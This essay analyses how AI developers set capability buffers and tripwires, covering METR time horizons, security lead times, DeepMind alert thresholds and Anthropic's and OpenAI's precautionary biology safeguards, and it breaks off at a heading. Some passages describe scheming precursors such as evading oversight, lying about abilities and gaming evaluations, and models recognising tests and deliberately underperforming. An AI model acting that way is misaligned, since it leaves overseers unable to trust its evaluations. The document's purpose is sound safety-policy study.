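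METR published values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and called none of them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, much larger than any buffer Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed. If a tripwire were set at 64 hours, the model would be far below it on the lowest value, barely past it on the middle one and well past it on the highest.

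One reason is that few long tasks have reliable human times. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in METR's revised set had times from people who had done them, and METR had to rely on estimates for the rest. In the November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. So *m* is growing while *D* is shrinking.

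Later in November the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as exact, whereas the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

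The effect of a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 depends on how the developer defines its tripwire. If the developer sets both the trigger point and the tripwire by results on the same tasks, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between the two. But if the tripwire comes from a judgement about the world, for instance that the danger starts when a model can do a month of skilled work, the error uses up as much as 1.2 doublings of the buffer.

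The same multiple of time horizon is also a bigger step in difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tenfold buffer would give far less protection within the 2 to 30 minute range than above it.

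This is a particular case of the problem raised in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. No scale has units that always represent the same amount of capability. A small gain in a benchmark score can be a big gain in ability, or the reverse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem by combining many benchmarks in one statistical model, so that the scale continues after models have mastered the easier tests. But that scale still measures general ability, and a dangerous skill can improve at a different rate. A careful developer could work out *b* on two scales and use the answer that makes it act earlier.

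### Gains after the test

Two terms in the inequality represent capability that a test does not show. *e* is capability the model already has when tested but the evaluators miss, and *p* is capability it gains later, when someone finds a better way to use it or trains it further.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and others (2023), was an early attempt to measure such gains. They reviewed published results for five kinds of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that lets a model work in several steps), choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. They compared these by estimating how much more training compute would have given the same improvement on the same benchmark. Most of the techniques matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched the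 gain from increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

A single fivefold gain reduces a sixfold buffer to a factor of 1.2. The figures should not simply be multiplied together, because the techniques overlap and each helps mainly on certain tasks. They also come from 2023 models and from a review that ran no new experiments. But they show that *p* was large enough to use up almost all of the buffer Anthropic announced that year.

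Anthropic covered part of this in its definition of the danger level. Under its first policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous capability or could gain it through further work for less than 1 percent of its training cost, using the best techniques known at the time. Evaluators therefore had to try the known improvements before clearing a model. The definition left out undiscovered techniques, which Anthropic acknowledged were hard to estimate. The company said that higher safety levels might need a more conservative buffer because of the pace of such improvements.

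The period *p* has to cover depends on the safeguard. While a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can test it again when a new technique appears and restrict it if necessary. The buffer therefore has to cover gains until the developer has run the next test and responded to it. After a theft, the thief can apply every technique that anyone publishes for as long as the weights are useful. For weight security, *p* has to cover years of improvements, so the same model may need a larger buffer against theft than against misuse by customers.

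In a call for research proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, said researchers did not understand how improvements after training would affect a model's performance. It asked which advances should lead a developer to retest a released model. It cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example of how fast scores could rise. Leading models scored below 2 percent when the set came out, and o3 later scored 25 percent. That jump overstates how much any one model improved, because o3 was a new model, used far more computation to answer, and was tested at OpenAI, which had access to the problems.

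OpenAI released better evidence in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its models over several years. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including the shift to reasoning models, came after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3.

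This is a problem for a buffer in effective compute, at least if the developer estimates effective compute from that loss, as Anthropic's first policy suggested. Over three years at METR's seven-month doubling time, time horizons would have risen more than thirtyfold while the loss hardly moved. A rule that required tests only after a fourfold rise in effective compute might never have triggered one. Testing every three months, which Anthropic also required and later relaxed to every six, would have detected the change. The data may not be reliable, though, because OpenAI's models split text into pieces in different ways, which affects the loss, and the set of test text was small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

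### Safeguards that take years

Lead times vary widely between safeguards. Blocking a newly discovered jailbreak can be quick, while protecting model weights against a government may take years. Many companies' commitments on weight security draw on a 2024 report by RAND, a policy research organisation, which sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Painter describes SL3 as strong enough to deter hacking groups without state backing. SL4 and SL5 are meant to withstand attacks by states, and SL5 is for the top-priority attacks of the most capable states. Painter said in 2025 that people still disagreed about whether a company could keep a state out, and for how long.

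Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of the time needed at the lower end. The company was already working on its ASL-3 security measures, aimed mainly at non-state attackers, in September 2023, and it put the ASL-3 standard into effect 20 months later, in May 2025. The work may have needed less time, since no model had yet made the measures necessary. Still, time horizons grow about sevenfold in 20 months if they double every seven months, and 32-fold if they double every four.

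Lead time also depends on who has to do the work. Painter mentioned companies at the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting the company's research and moving the whole team onto security. A large company with experience protecting email from foreign governments starts much further ahead. A buffer that gives one company enough time could be far too short for another, even if their models are identical. Painter also observed that commitments lead companies to hire security staff sooner, which shortens the lead time before any trigger fires.

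The table shows how much buffer the lead time requires if the developer does not pause and every other term is zero. The figures in brackets are the time horizons at which the trigger would have to fire for a hypothetical tripwire of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Lead time | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3x (49 hours) | 8x (20 hours) | 17x (9 hours) |
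| 2 years | 11x (15 hours) | 64x (2.5 hours) | 300x (32 minutes) |
| 5 years | 380x (25 minutes) | 33,000x (18 seconds) | 1.5 million x (0.4 seconds) |

A one-year lead time is manageable at the slower rates, though the bracketed figures are already in the range where METR's measurements become unreliable. Whether a two-year lead time is manageable depends almost entirely on the doubling time. A five-year lead time leaves no useful trigger at any of the three rates. At the slowest rate, the trigger would have to fire at a time horizon of 25 minutes, which o3 had passed by 2025. At the fastest, it would have to fire below the shortest tasks METR uses, which take a person about a second, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A constant doubling time over five years is not a safe assumption, but progress would have to slow a great deal to change this result.

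When every current model is past the trigger, the developer has to start on the safeguard now, whatever the next test shows. It can still make the last part of the work conditional on a test result. If research, purchasing and construction begin at once and only the final six months of installation wait for that result, the buffer has to cover six months of lead time, which takes a factor of 2.8 at a four-month doubling time. The developer also avoids working under the most disruptive measures, such as tight limits on which staff can work with the model, for years before it needs them.

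Developers then need another reason to do the earlier work, because no test result will ever trigger it. If security against a determined state turns out to be impossible, starting earlier does not help either, and a developer whose commitment requires that security can keep its promise only by stopping.

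## Evidence that a capability is approaching

A developer that postpones some safeguards until a model gets closer to the tripwire needs a sign of when to start on them. Waiting until a model does the dangerous thing would be too late, so developers give models tests that are easier than the real task, look for simpler skills that the dangerous capability depends on, and make forecasts. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls its early warning indicators "yellow lines".

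### Easier tests

As in the adviser example, an easy test is informative mainly when the model fails it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has the capability. A model with the capability would pass the test 98 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time. If the model fails, the estimate falls to 0.2 percent. If it passes, the estimate rises only to about 9 percent, and the developer has learned little except that it needs a harder test. Once models without the capability pass 95 percent of the time, a pass barely changes the estimate.

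Developers test in stages, starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones when the cheap ones no longer show that a model is safely short of a dangerous capability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, gives an example of this approach. The company chooses ordinary benchmarks and sets a "pre-hazard threshold" on each, well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. METR leaves the thresholds blank but gives scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 percent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73 percent and GPT-4o 57 percent. When a model reaches any one of these thresholds, or any of a separate set of scores for general ability, the company immediately moves to more demanding measures. The company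 skips the cheap stage for models specially trained on chemical or biological data.

In the heavier stage, evaluators look for tasks that seem to be prerequisites of the hazardous capability and that the model cannot do, even when they try as hard as a malicious person with the weights would. This can include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks. Before it trains a leading model further, the company must also argue in writing that the next round of training won't take the model past a hazardous level without the necessary safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve the argument. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

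METR also wants the company to publish two kinds of score. An early warning threshold is a score below which the company is confident that the model lacks the hazardous capability. A hazardous capability indicator is the company's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The gap between the two is a buffer measured in test points, and outsiders could watch a series of models cross it. However, the indicator is a guess about models that don't exist yet.

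The last tests in the series are the limit evals that Karnofsky proposed. Even if nobody runs them, they are useful as a standard for designing quicker tests. A team can use any quick test as long as it can argue that a model must pass it to do well on the limit eval. Without that argument, a model's failure on the quick test is not evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability.

Karnofsky sketched limit evals for several dangers. For cyberattacks, people like the staff of a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations and report the vulnerabilities they found, as penetration testers do. For persuasion, a professional would try to use the model to beat the lowest known cost per vote changed. For help to state weapons programmes, he pointed to the Nth Country Experiment, a precedent from before AI in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked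 physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. These evals all measure what people achieve with the model's help, which is closer to the real risk than a score on a set of questions.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was built around easier tests. It defined "critical capability levels", its term for tripwires, and promised "early warning evaluations" that would flag when a model might reach one before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a footnote, the buffer was the same size, and DeepMind would choose evaluations it was confident a model would pass before coming that close to a critical level.

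Google DeepMind's testing interval and minimum buffer were both a factor of six, so the minimum left no margin in the worst case, whereas Anthropic's first policy left a factor of 1.5. The evaluations might give a warning earlier than the minimum required, and the three-month rule might bring the next test forward, but the plan included no time for interpreting results or installing safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as building more precise evaluations.

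Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties the tests to events. DeepMind makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. DeepMind always compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which stops a series of small improvements from adding up unnoticed. But if the worry is theft, a first full assessment just before release comes late, because the weights already exist and could be stolen. DeepMind does say it carries out its risk management process throughout development, as appropriate.

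DeepMind's trigger is now an "alert threshold", which can be based on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores. When a model reaches one, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This option has the same weakness as the one in Anthropic's first policy, because the company evaluates the threshold only after a model has reached it.

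Several Gemini models have reached alert thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Model | Cyber alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | reached | reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | reached | not reached, under revised rules |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | reached | reached |

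The 2025 results come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and the last row comes from its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert, according to a model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas. DeepMind judged that none of these models reached a critical level. It did not repeat the full assessment for the next release. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the 3.7 Flash results, on the grounds that the newer model was not materially more capable in the relevant domains.

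The CBRN column is hard to read as a trend. Deep Think reached the alert, and DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. After Deep Think, DeepMind revised its framework to look more directly at expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the alert, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning benchmark. Nine months later, 3.7 Flash reached the alert because some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. The average result was modest, and the model needed expert steering to produce certain details. Someone who saw only the sequence of results might think that the risk fell in late 2025 and then rose again. DeepMind kept its mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro anyway, so the change in framework probably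 did little to reduce protection in this case.

DeepMind's cyber alert has been on for more than a year. It is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and at least five models have set it off without reaching that level. The alert may be too sensitive, or the buffer may be large. DeepMind has used the time to deploy mitigations. But because the alert is already on, any further warning has to come from a harder test.

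Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of its cyber skills benchmark but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Neither result shows how quickly the model is approaching the dangerous capability, because the first version leaves little room for improvement and the second is still too hard to measure any. The zero also doesn't rule out that the model can solve some challenges of this kind. If the 13 challenges are a random sample of similar ones, a model that can solve a fifth of such challenges will still score zero about one time in 18.

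For AI research, DeepMind can look at how much its models are accelerating its own work, as well as at test results. This is sensible because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. But the lower of its two critical levels in this area is a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. DeepMind can only observe that after it has happened, so any warning has to come from smaller gains beforehand.

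In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels. These are lower tripwires, not buffers, because DeepMind defines them by a lesser harm ("significant" instead of "severe") and applies safeguards proportionate to that harm.

### Skills the danger depends on

A test score shows a developer that a model is better than the last one, but not what it still lacks. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed breaking a dangerous capability into the simpler skills it requires and watching for them. They call these precursory capabilities and define them by a "but for" test, in which a skill counts only if the dangerous act would be impossible without it.

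They illustrate this with a burglar who wants to empty a vault. The burglar needs to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, precision, hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. The burglar also needs the more basic abilities to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Someone who can't hold a tool is a long way from robbing the vault, and a trained locksmith is much closer.

Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones of increasing danger that end at a red line. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, the system can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. In later zones, it can reason about the need to undermine oversight, and then it can pursue goals covertly and lie about its abilities. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without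 anyone noticing. They intend the order to be causal, since a system can't work out that it should undermine its overseers before it understands that others can affect it. Thresholds in company policies are mostly levels of ability with no such link between them.

The zones were designed for sharing information. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institute would guard the information more closely as models moved towards the red line. The zones could also trigger safeguards in steps. A company might start planning when a model enters one zone, hire staff at the next and restrict access at the one after that. This suits safeguards with long lead times better than a single trigger does.

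The idea of precursors comes from event trees, which are used in nuclear safety. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Engineers follow the branches to see which combinations of failures end in damage, and estimate how likely each combination is. The zones keep the intermediate steps but have no probabilities, and in the scheming example they form a single line. Pistillo and Stix recommend that later versions link the skills in a network.

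The branches matter because a model may reach the end by another route. A burglar who can't pick locks can drill through the door, bribe a guard or steal the combination. Lockpicking therefore fails the "but for" test, and lacking that skill doesn't rule out a burglary. To rule one out, you would have to find a missing skill on every route, including those nobody has thought of. AI models also work with people and software that can supply what they lack. A model that is bad at interpreting photographs of an experiment can ask the user to describe what happened.

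Using more basic skills as precursors helps only partly. Every way of breaking into a vault probably requires being able to perceive it somehow, so perception is a safe choice as a precursor, but almost everyone has it, so it is very weak evidence that someone is a burglar. A more specific skill is stronger evidence that the danger is close, but it is also more likely that a model could become dangerous without it. A developer that bases a trigger on precursors has to choose between an early warning that fires for nearly every model and a late one that might not fire at all.

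Google DeepMind uses a version of this approach for misaligned models. Its researchers argued that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had basic situational awareness and could evade oversight as well as the best humans can. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. By August 2026, it had found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly identify when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.

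Those skills also affect the other evidence. A model that can recognise a test might fail it on purpose, so failure no longer shows that the capability is far off. In the made-up example, a failure lowered the chance of the capability from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. If a capable model deliberately failed 30 percent of the tests it could pass, a failure would lower the chance only to about 3 percent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that this model is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors, and that the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed. He also notes that Google's summary of the assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". It may therefore already be too late for early warning of some capabilities.

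### Forecasts

Forecasts can trigger action before any model does well on a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 required the company to harden its security if it reached or was "forecasted to reach" the "high" level of pre-mitigation risk in any category. Of the three kinds of evidence, only forecasts are in the same unit as lead time. A developer that needs a year for its security work can directly compare that year with a forecast of when the capability will arrive, but not with a test score.

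Many triggers depend on a forecast even when they look like plain test scores. DeepMind's alert thresholds depend on an estimate of how much a model could improve before the next assessment. Under the METR template, the company estimates how much training compute its models would need to pass each threshold. It shares forecasts of when they will do so with its chief executive and staff, and consults an outside auditor on its estimates every three to six months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out DeepMind's wider safety plan, says that developers can use forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold to decide when to prepare mitigations.

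The quality of such forecasts depends on the method and on what they predict. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for about 100 public models, reduced them to a few underlying dimensions of ability, and related those to training compute within each family of models. They could predict from weaker models how stronger ones would do on tasks where the ability had seemed to appear suddenly, and from simple benchmarks how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. These models already existed, and predicting their performance is easier than predicting the next model's.

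In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models by checking how well each would have predicted known results. They then forecast about a year ahead, predicting that the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was slightly too high, though the researchers had worried that it might be too low. A developer would still have to judge what a benchmark score implies about dangerous capabilities, and the study doesn't test that step.

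Expert judgement can cover the dangerous capability more directly, but it has been less accurate. Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most did not expect it before 2030. The institute then had the test run and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team. A company that had waited for those experts to predict that the capability was near would have acted years too late. The experts made this error even though they were forecasting a test score, which is better defined than a real-world danger. They may not have known how good current models were, which a developer that tests its own models every few months would know.

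### When cyber capability outran its trend

Cyber capability is hard to forecast because it has grown so fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. In May 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

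The revision alone shortens a buffer considerably. A fourfold buffer in task length lasts 16 months if the length doubles every 8 months, but only a little over 9 months if it doubles every 4.7. A company that needs a year to install safeguards would finish four months early under the old estimate and almost three months late under the new one.

A jump above the trend can use up some or all of the buffer at once. Suppose that, on trend, the next model would be exactly at the trigger point, a quarter of the tripwire level, but it turns out to be twice as capable as that. One of the buffer's two doublings is already gone when the developer first tests the model. If growth then returns to a doubling time of 4.7 months, the rest of the buffer lasts 4.7 months. If the model is instead four times as capable as the trend predicted, it has already reached the tripwire, and the developer has had no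 advance warning.

The developer's next step depends on whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a faster trend. If it is a one-off, the developer can shift the whole trend line up and keep the old doubling time. If the trend is now twice as fast, the remaining half of the buffer will last less than two and a half months, and every future buffer will have to be larger. Two models above the line are too few to tell which has happened. Until more results come in, it seems wise to plan for the faster trend, because the developer can relax later if that proves wrong but can't recover months lost by wrongly assuming a one-off.

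The inequality in the previous section assumes steady growth, so it needs another term for jumps. A developer could estimate this term from how far past models fell from the trend line. If they typically scattered by half a doubling in either direction, and the scatter followed a bell curve, the developer would need to add about 0.8 of a doubling, a factor of 1.8, to be 95 percent confident that the next model would stay below the tripwire. The true figure could easily be larger, because there are only a few past models to go on and the latest ones are above every earlier trend.

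Shah and colleagues assume that general capability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. But they explicitly assume nothing about the pace in calendar time, because AI might speed up its own development. A model can therefore be far above a trend drawn against dates and still be about where its developer expected, given the compute and research that went into it. In that case, a buffer measured in effective compute could be large enough even if one measured in months is too short. This gives some reassurance to the developer, which knows its own inputs, but much less to outsiders who see only release dates and scores.

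Under its rules, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Lowering the alert threshold for cyberattacks now would achieve nothing, because Gemini models have exceeded it since 2.5 Pro. DeepMind can still test more often, with tests hard enough to show how much of the buffer is left.

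## Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

When tests can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can wait for better evidence or apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic chose the second option in version 2.0 of its policy, and OpenAI has made similar decisions about biology and cybersecurity.

### How doubt works as a trigger

Whether a trigger requires proof of danger or proof of safety matters mainly when the evidence is poor. In that case, a developer that waits for proof of danger keeps its existing safeguards until someone produces that proof, while a developer that requires proof of safety must apply stronger safeguards until it can show they are unnecessary.

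This reverses both the burden of proof and the effect of bad testing. If a trigger requires proof of danger, a company that tests rarely or carelessly is less likely to set it off. Under Anthropic's rule, that company would have nothing to support its case and would have to upgrade. The burden also falls on the developer, which is best able to meet it because it has the model, the staff and the computing power. All this assumes that whoever judges the company's case is willing to reject it.

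Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15 percent chance that its model has the capability. It would not act if its rule is to wait until the capability is more likely than not, but it would if it tolerates at most a 5 percent chance. Anthropic never specified what probability it would accept, so two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

A developer that can't say whether a model needs ASL-3 safeguards may not know whether it needs ASL-4 safeguards either. Anthropic therefore required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model under ASL-3 was far enough below the capability levels that called for ASL-4 safeguards, and the company again bore the burden of proof.

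In a footnote, Anthropic allowed for a "substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to a danger level but still could not rule out the risk. That period is the buffer, and its length depends on how good the tests are rather than on anyone's choice.

Suppose the errors in a developer's capability estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. To be 95 percent confident that a model is below the tripwire, the developer needs an estimate at least 1.64 doublings below it. The trigger therefore fires when the estimate reaches about a third of the tripwire level, or about a tenth if the standard deviation is two doublings. If capability doubles every four months, the buffer lasts less than seven months in the first case and about thirteen in the second.

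So the buffer is widest when the developer knows least, which is sensible. But a better test shortens the buffer without speeding up the safeguards. If the safeguards take nine months to install, they will be ready in time with the poorer test but more than two months late with the better one. A developer with good tests therefore still has to start preparing based on a forecast, before it has any real doubt about its current model.

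### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic acted on a forecast in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released in February, was far enough below the danger level to keep its ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided after that launch to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected them to need several rounds of corrections.

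A model would reach the danger level if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic tested for this partly with a small controlled trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

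*Claude 4*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published with the model, reports that the control group scored 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points. The uplift was therefore 2.53 times, slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. If the two scores were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. A trigger that required an uplift above 2.8 would not have fired, but the trial was far too small to show that the true uplift was below 2.8.

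The other evidence was also mixed. Some outside experts who tested Opus 4 told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. But both Opus 4 and the smaller new model, Sonnet 4, made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding, according to the system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models were by then scoring close to perfect on most public multiple-choice benchmarks related to biological risk. High scores on those tests therefore could not settle the question.

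Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the capability in Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that the risk was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Under the same rule, Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time but showed more modest gains that did not approach the level of concern.

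The safeguards for customers centred on classifiers that block a narrow range of content, at first only content related to biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the protections on many different requests. In an earlier round of this programme, it had tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need them. This was a good use of the buffer, because the company could find faults in the safeguards before anyone's safety depended on them.

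Anthropic described more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Two people had to authorise access to them, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Since the weights are very large, a thief would need either a long time or a conspicuous burst of traffic. Earlier that month, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision made the commitment's security requirement somewhat easier to meet just before it took effect.

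Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. In July 2026, 14 months later, it was still applying ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 5. It wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the capability to help with known chemical and biological weapons, which is similar to its wording about Opus 4. Several generations of stronger models had made the capability more plausible, but Anthropic was still acting without being certain of it.

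### ChatGPT agent and a rating that stayed provisional

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and it also requires them during development if the model is Critical.

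In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. In July it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, without having shown that the agent could help a novice cause biological harm.

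OpenAI was still rating its models on this basis in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level in biology, all on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI chose these because it thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. It compares each score with a threshold based on how well experts do.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
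|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Protocol questions with open answers | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a refusal could hide the ability to answer. Scored this way, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. On the test of tacit knowledge, it was above the threshold only because of this adjustment. Astra also refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes much of the apparent jump in its scores to safety training. Training a model to refuse more often can therefore make it look more dangerous on such a test, even if its knowledge is the same.

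OpenAI was considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because they might be too easy for current models. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said that studies in real laboratories might change it. Fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, the evidence had neither confirmed the original rating nor given OpenAI enough reason to withdraw it.

### What a laboratory trial could settle

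In February 2026, Hong and others published a randomised trial that tested practical skill more directly. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, about half of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group without it.

So few people finished that the comparison is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, which is rough for such small counts, the 95 percent interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without it to almost three times that rate. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect.

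The result still counts as evidence. Suppose someone had initially put a 30 percent chance on the models doubling a novice's completion rate and a 70 percent chance on them making no difference. The result is roughly 2.6 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the rate, so this person should lower the 30 percent to about 14 percent. But a developer that has to get the chance below 5 percent still couldn't rule the capability out.

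This is one reason why the trial does not prove the early triggers wrong. Another is that Anthropic and OpenAI claimed only that they could not rule out the capability, and in mid-2025 they had no trial of this kind to consult. A null result nine months after the launch of Opus 4 can't settle whether they were right to act, because that depends on what they could know at the time and on how burdensome the safeguards were.

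The trial doesn't show that the triggers were right either. Novices with AI did no better than those without it at what OpenAI considers a main obstacle. Anthropic's trial had found a large gain, but in written plans. The two results are compatible if models help people plan much more than they help them work with their hands. In that case, trials of written plans overstate the danger from novices, and developers should put less weight on those trials. Neither result is much evidence about the stronger models of 2026, and a new trial would face the same problem if only one novice in 15 finished the work without help.

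### Sabotage reports before the threshold

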